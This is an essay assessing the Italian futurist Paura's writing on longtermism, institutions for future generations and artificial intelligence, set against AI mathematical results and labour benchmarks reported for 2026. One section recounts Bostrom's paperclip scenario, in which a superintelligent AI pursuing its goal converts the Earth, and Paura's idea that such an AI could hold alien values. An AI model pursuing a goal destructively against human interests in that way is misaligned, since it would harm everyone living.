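The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, called longtermism the world's most dangerous secular creed in a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. Torres thinks it depends on an analogy between a person and humanity as a whole. When a gifted person dies young, we mourn what they might have achieved, and longtermists think of extinction as the same loss on a cosmic scale. Torres rejects the analogy and fears that somebody might excuse terrible harm to living people in order to protect humanity's potential. If that potential matters above all else, a disaster that kills many millions but leaves it intact looks like a small setback. Torres also thinks that the powerful technologies needed to fulfil this potential are a main source of the danger.

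Ord answers that people can worry about extinction without accepting that arithmetic. *The Precipice* gives several independent reasons for concern, including the lives of people already here, what we owe to the generations who built the civilisation we inherited, and the value of a species that may be alone in the universe. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, which would alarm even someone who cared only about their own grandchildren. MacAskill adds that good long-term consequences do not justify violating people's rights.

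These replies answer fairly well the charge that longtermism permits atrocities, at least for people who accept MacAskill's limits. They are much weaker on priorities, which are part of what Torres objects to. A donor can respect everybody's rights and still move money from malaria to AI safety because future people outnumber present ones.

Paura takes neither side in the dispute between longtermists and their critics over how much weight the distant future should have. Paura worries about who gets to talk about that future, and fears that people will associate any mention of the long term with Musk's "sect" and reject long-term thinking along with it. Some of Paura's examples come from fiction. Musk admires Asimov's *Foundation* and Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which artificial intelligence serves a humanity free of material need. Paura describes both authors as left-wing progressives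 who would have been horrified by Musk, and contrasts them with the libertarian transhumanism that also shaped him.

The opposite error is presentism, by which Paura means a society's confinement to present concerns and its inability to imagine a different future. Paura remembers it as the great vice of the modern age, but thinks some critics of longtermism now treat it almost as a virtue. The example is falling birth rates. Musk calls population decline by far the greatest threat to civilisation, and Chiusi sees a short step from there to opposing abortion. Paura thinks the worry is reasonable anyway, because no society is ready for rapid ageing. They add that fewer births will not automatically help the planet, since richer people have fewer children but consume more. (This shows only that a smaller population is no guarantee of lower consumption. At any given income, fewer people still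 consume less.)

Paura also recalls that people dismissed Bill Gates's warnings about a pandemic and the Club of Rome's warnings about endless growth as alarmism. Paura argues that if everyone else stops talking about the long term, technological solutionists will design a future to suit rich, white, Western men, and the rest of us will have no alternative to an endless present.

This is a good argument against critics who reject long-term thinking, but Torres is not one of them. Torres's *Aeon* essay explicitly distinguishes longtermism from caring about the long term or future generations, which is the distinction Paura wants people to make. Paura cites Torres only for the slogan. The argument would be stronger if Paura had named a critic who defends presentism.

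### Institutions for people not yet born

Paura's best evidence that people can think long-term without sharing Musk's views comes from institutions. In 2013 the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, chaired by Pascal Lamy, the former head of the World Trade Organization, published *Now for the Long Term*. Its members, who included the economist Amartya Sen and the Chilean politician Michelle Bachelet, wanted to reform world institutions to pay more attention to distant challenges and later generations. Paura asks whether anyone would call that longtermist extremism. Rees, who did not share Musk's faith in technology, also founded a centre for existential risk at Cambridge and pressed for a British parliamentary committee on future generations. Paura admits that the two camps were not wholly separate, since the Oxford Martin School also housed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute,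 where Ord worked.

The third example is Italy, where Parliament amended the constitution in 2022. Article 9 now protects the environment, biodiversity and ecosystems "also in the interest of future generations". According to ASviS's summary, the revised Article 41 allows the law to direct economic activity towards environmental as well as social ends. Paura welcomes these developments but does not propose a particular Italian body or procedure in the essay. Paura and the Italian Institute for the Future have mainly sought to teach people to think about the future.

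Other Italians have made more detailed proposals. Pietrabissa and Poli note that school and university programmes do not teach long-term and systemic thinking, and suggest an introductory "lesson zero" for students, modules in doctoral courses and free online courses. They thank Paura and five others for comments. Their paper is part of Ecosistema Futuro, a partnership that ASviS launched in May 2025 and which soon had more than 60 members. Ecosistema Futuro has since been planning a national assembly on the future, with seven themes. It also organises a radio series, and in September 2026 Paura was the guest on Radio Radicale's *Imparare ad abitare il "tempo profondo", contro la trappola del presente* (2026) ("Learning to Inhabit 'Deep Time', against the Trap of the Present").

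Bandera, Battini and Lippi (2025), in *Verso l'ecosistema italiano di strategic foresight* ("Towards the Italian Strategic Foresight Ecosystem"), found separate foresight experiments at the ministries of the environment, foreign affairs and defence, the Treasury and the civil protection department. No single office directs them. The National School of Administration, which published the study, has offered training in foresight since 2018 and does the most to connect the people involved.

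According to the Senato della Repubblica, the constitutional amendment led to the generational impact assessment that Parliament introduced with Law 167 of November 2025. Officials must examine a measure's social and environmental effects on young people and future generations before the government adopts it. Italian regions and municipalities had already tried the method, and France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium use versions of it. The law came into force on 29 November 2025, according to the Dipartimento per le politiche giovanili's *Dibattiti e riforme attuali* ("Current Debates and Reforms"), but it excludes decree-laws, emergency measures that take effect at once and that Parliament must later confirm. That is a large gap, as Cavalli (2026), in *Valutazione impatto generazionale sui giovani* ("Generational Impact Assessment for the Young"), counted 143 decree-laws since 2022.

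Putting the law into practice has been slow. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri (2026) issued rules for a national observatory in June, and Bisol and Capoani (2026), in *Una misura del conto lasciato ai giovani* ("A Measure of the Bill Left to the Young"), date its creation to 30 September. On 14 October Cavalli pointed out that the detailed rules for the assessment had been due in May. The prime minister's decree setting out those rules is also dated 14 October, but it appeared in the official gazette only on 3 December. NT+ Diritto's *Leggi sotto esame generazionale* ("Laws under Generational Scrutiny") explains that the decree will take effect only when the government publishes a new guide to regulatory impact analysis. A year after the law came into force, the new procedure had still not begun.

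Bisol and Capoani want the assessment to reveal costs that governments pass on to later taxpayers. Italy's public debt stood at 138.9% of national income in early 2026, the second-highest ratio in the European Union, while the country spent less than the EU average on education and research. Borrowing for productive investment can leave the next generation with an asset as well as a debt, so officials would have to judge what each measure buys. But the assessment only provides information, and a government can still adopt a measure after reading that it will harm future generations. *La Verifica di Impatto Generazionale* ("The Generational Impact Check"), a legal study, considers whether ignoring the new rules could make a law unconstitutional under Article 9 or Article 81, which governs the state budget.

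## Artificial intelligence in Paura's essays and the evidence of 2026

Paura was writing about artificial intelligence five years before ChatGPT. On 30 October 2017 Quaderni d'Altri Tempi published two of Paura's pieces on the history of AI, one an essay about golems, androids and algorithms and the other an interview about the engineering. In June 2025 Paura published a much more disillusioned essay on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Eighteen months later, its complaints about who profits from such machines and what they are for have held up better than its claims about what they cannot do, most of which have aged badly.

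### Golems, androids and aliens

Paura's *In cerca del fantasma dentro la macchina* ("In Search of the Ghost in the Machine") starts from a remark Louis Pauwels and Jacques Bergier made in 1960, that inventors begin by imitating nature, as when the first flying machine looks like a bird, but the resemblance is nearly always useless. Paura applies this to thinking machines. In Jewish legend a rabbi can bring a clay man, the golem, to life if he keeps the religious law, and Paura reads Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a secular version of that condition. Fritz Lang and Philip K. Dick imagined androids that nobody could tell from people. But engineers gave up the human shape and built machines for particular jobs, and eventually bots spread through the internet as software with no body at all.

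Paura thought machines became harder to understand as they became less like us. His examples were a Google neural network that produced psychedelic images and two Facebook chatbots that were supposed to agree on how to share some objects but drifted from English into a language of their own. He wondered whether the bots were plotting, then remarked that people who see human intentions in mere algorithms are still thinking magically.

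Even so, Paura found Nick Bostrom's best-known scenario plausible. In it, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible becomes superintelligent to do it better, and converts the Earth into paper clips. Paura rejected the objection that such an intelligent machine would notice the harm, because it assumes the machine would think like us. He argued that a different kind of intelligence would have different values, and that an AI built for theoretical physics might turn the planet into a particle accelerator. This answers the objection, but it shows only that we can't count on the machine sharing our values, not that its values would be dangerous. Paura concluded that future AIs might in effect be alien intelligences. The Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human, would then be useless, and researchers might do better to borrow methods from the search for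 extraterrestrial signals.

In the interview, *Come è difficile sognare topolini elettrici* ("How Hard It Is to Dream of Electric Mice"), Paura talks to Lorenzo Pinna, a science journalist on the Italian television programme *Superquark*. Paura's introduction blames the field's disappointments partly on the naivety of researchers who wanted to imitate human intelligence without knowing how it works. Programmers first wrote rules by hand, but by the 1980s the rules had become too complicated to manage. Later systems learned from data instead, and sometimes found patterns that weren't there. In his answers, Pinna doubted that machines would match human intelligence in 20 or even 50 years. One project had needed an IBM supercomputer drawing megawatts of power to simulate 10,000 mouse neurons, while a human brain runs on about 40 watts. Pinna saw no need to prepare defences against superintelligence,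 and worried more about ordinary AI influencing military decisions without careful supervision.

The two pieces came out on the same day and support opposite conclusions. If Pauwels and Bergier were right, engineers can build an intelligent machine without understanding the brain, just as they built flying machines without feathers.

By April 2023 Paura was closer to Pinna's view of when superintelligence might arrive, but not to Pinna's view of preparing for it. In the essay on Elon Musk, Paura conceded that superintelligence was not imminent and might never come, but asked whether it was necessarily wrong to consider the risks of future AI as long as present problems weren't neglected. That condition is sensible regardless of whether or when superintelligence arrives.

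### *La grande (dis)illusione*

Paura's *La grande (dis)illusione tra IA e next big thing* ("The Great (Dis)illusion between AI and the Next Big Thing"), dated 6 June 2025, reviews three books and asks why a world with talking computers doesn't feel like *Star Trek*. One book is about quantum computers. According to Paura, the grand hopes for them have shrunk to tasks such as planning delivery routes. The other two are about AI. *AI & Conflicts 02* is a collection of critical essays, while *L'intelligenza condivisa* ("Shared Intelligence") is by Ethan Mollick, a business school teacher who is far more hopeful. Paura draws on both, so readers can easily mistake claims from these books for Paura's own.

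In the collection, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli wants to replace the question "Can a machine think?" with "Can a statistical model think?" and calls AI an instrument that detects patterns beyond the reach of the human mind. Paura says everyone should agree with this, but adds that people wanted machines that could do what people cannot, and instead got statistical variants of themselves that are only faster. Because the models reason like humans, Paura argues, they make the same mistakes, and until recently a user could still trick one into believing that a kilo of iron weighs more than a kilo of hay. This argument fits badly with Pasquinelli's premise, because an instrument that finds patterns no human can see is more than a fast human. Paura also calls the models liars and narcissists that wanted to fool us. Taken literally, this is the same magical thinking that Paura complained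 about in 2017.

Paura also calls generative AI "predictable" and "banal". He says readers can spot its text within a few lines, however much anyone polishes it, and that its images all share a style. Yet earlier in the essay he quotes with approval Mollick's description of AI as "the exact opposite of predictable and reliable". Both can be right, since a chatbot may always write in the same flat style but answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. But Mollick also says that the models can surprise people with innovative solutions, which is harder to reconcile with what Paura goes on to say.

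Pasquinelli holds that machine learning never invents anything and only reproduces the statistical frequencies of past data. He calls the result the *inavvertibilità del nuovo*, roughly the impossibility of noticing the new. Paura takes this to mean that generative models can neither recognise the unexpected nor produce it, and infers that they cannot really predict. They can extend a trend, as much simpler algorithms already could, but they miss weak signals, the first faint signs of a change. This is the essay's most important claim for futures researchers, because much of their work is looking for such signals.

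Domenico Quaranta, another contributor to the collection, makes the charge of theft, calling AI a "plagiarist technology". Technology companies trained their models on copyrighted texts and images without crediting or paying the people who made them. Paura agrees, and points out that artists who had campaigned for years to move beyond copyright now defend it as their only protection. He is also impatient with Mollick's optimism. Billions of people can use the models, but they can't see or change the code. Mollick says that people can hand over trivial tasks, but he asked ChatGPT how to write the next chapter of his book, which is not a trivial task.

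Paura ends with two explanations of how this happened. The first is that people built machines to write and draw for them because they could think of nothing better, which Paura blames on the loss of utopias and a culture stuck in an extended present. The second is that a single will to replace human beings lies behind AI, quantum computing and the commercial space industry. Paura calls this the only real, though unconscious, aim of the modern economy, and promises to return to the point but gives no argument for it in the essay. The two explanations call for different remedies. People who lack imagination can learn to imagine something else, as Paura's institute tries to teach them, but that won't help much if the economy pushes towards replacement whatever they imagine.

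### Proofs that nobody expected

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its AI had produced. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient method is likely to do even slightly better than a standard approximation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) described the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Proofs in this area usually depend on a code, a way of writing out a possible answer with so much repetition that a few random checks will expose an error. Specialists would have expected one of two codes, but Moshkovitz found that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code", which she called "alien craziness".

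Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof that used a more natural code, and a faster version of her would presumably have found that proof. Her description is much closer to the alien intelligences of Paura's 2017 essay than to the statistical variants of 2025.

Matrix multiplication is a better test of predictability because the experts had a favourite answer. The time a computer needs to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n* to some power. The school method gives a power of 3, and Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that a lower one was possible. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues over the decades who were extremely confident that the true value was 2. OpenAI's AI proved in October that 9/4 was achievable and in November that nothing lower is possible, whereas a system that merely repeated the most common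 opinion in its training data would have answered 2.

That same month the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, ironically uses a 2021 label for language models, which implies that they only string together likely words. Paura doesn't use the label, but he makes much the same point with the phrase "statistical variants".

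These results refute Pasquinelli's claim, which Paura adopted, that generative models cannot produce anything new. They also refute Paura's claim that the models are only faster versions of ourselves. "Statistical" may still be a fair description of how companies train the models, but it does not define the limits of their abilities. Human proofs also recombine existing mathematics, so recombination does not make the models' proofs any less new. Pinna's reason for doubt also fails, because the models proved these theorems before anyone had explained how the brain works.

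Paura inferred that AI is poor at anticipating social change from its lack of novelty. That premise no longer holds, but this does not show that AI is good at anticipating social change, and no program can check a scenario the way Lean checks a proof. In March 2026 Paura sat on a panel about generative AI, productivity and scenarios for 2030 at an event of the Politecnico di Milano. The organisers' slides, Osservatorio AI4Innovation's *AI e declino demografico* (2026) ("AI and Demographic Decline"), list as an advantage of AI that it can detect weak signals in patents, scientific papers and online conversations before trends appear in reports. This is the opposite of what Paura had written nine months earlier, but the slides include no test of the claim.

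The proofs also do not settle whether AI prose is banal. Moshkovitz said the Unique Games paper was so badly written that no one could read it without an AI's help, which criticises its style but not for being banal.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on ordinary work by giving them real paid freelance projects and measuring how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. Paura's essay was then four months old, and his disappointment fairly described what AI agents could do for a paying client. Thirteen months after the October result, Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

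The index measures whether the work is good enough to deliver, and competent but unoriginal work can pass. The rise therefore doesn't refute the charge of banality either. Given the rise, though, Paura's remark that people had to find the machines something to do looks dated.

Paura's 2023 remark on superintelligence has held up better than his 2025 essay. Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, but in the same month its newest model still fell short on nearly three in five freelance projects, so AI does not yet surpass people at every kind of work. It was reasonable to say in 2023 that superintelligence was "not around the corner", but "perhaps never" is much harder to believe now.

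### Ownership, purpose and replacement

This evidence changes the complaint about payment but does not resolve it. If models could only rearrange their training data, everything they produced would be partly a copy, and "plagiarist" would describe the output. A given answer from a model that can produce something new may owe less to any particular author, but the companies still used those authors' work to build the model. Test scores cannot settle whether the companies should have paid for that work, because that is a question about rights.

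Mathematicians have raised a similar complaint. In September 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. As the Chinese news outlet 第一财经 reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) ("25 Fields Medallists Jointly Warn"), they complain that companies rushed out some solutions without citing earlier work, which led to serious disputes over credit and plagiarism. This is close to Quaranta's charge, except that the mathematicians ask for credit, which a company could give by writing its papers more carefully. Paying every author in a training set would be far harder.

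The resemblance is closer on the purpose of solving problems. For the medallists, solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Famous problems serve as landmarks because their solutions have usually brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplify through talks and discussion until students can learn them. 第一财经 reports the medallists' fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the ground in which ideas grow. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human.

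When Mollick praised AI for making people more productive, Paura made the same kind of objection and asked whether that was really what we wanted from it. In both cases, somebody has mistaken a measure of output for the purpose of the work. The medallists' version is stronger because they name the purpose, whereas Paura offers little beyond a general wish for something more like *Star Trek*. Their version also doesn't depend on the machines being banal, since they are worried precisely because the machines are good at mathematics. Paura's argument about purpose would be just as strong without his claims about what AI can do.

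Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. A "village of mathematicians" might likewise interpret what an AI produces. That may well work for the proofs of 2026, whose readers trained before AI could produce such work. It is less certain to work for later proofs, because students learn to do research partly by working on problems themselves, and the medallists are also concerned about how those students will learn.

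Paura's claim about replacement is the hardest to assess because it attributes an unconscious aim to an economy, which has no mind. A more modest reading is that each company replaces some staff to save money, and together they bring about a result that none of them chose. The Remote Labor Index makes this reading more plausible, because a company can replace people only in work that a machine does well enough. Paura's two criticisms of AI in 2025 therefore weakened each other, since the more banal and unreliable the machines were, the less people had to fear being replaced by them.

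The organisers of the Milan event took the opposite view of replacement. Osservatorio AI4Innovation's slides present AI as a way to help a shrinking workforce do more. Italy had only 370,000 births in 2024, and its median age of 49.1 is the highest in the European Union. Paura also worries about this demographic decline. The slides sketch three paths to 2030, in which companies use AI defensively to cut costs, spread it widely while redesigning jobs and retraining people, or run many trials with little effect. On this view, the outcome depends on the choices of organisations and governments rather than on the technology, and replacement is one of several possible futures, which is how a futures researcher would normally treat it. The share of Italian firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 16.4% in 2025, but these figures don't show whether the firms are using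 it to replace their staff or to help them.
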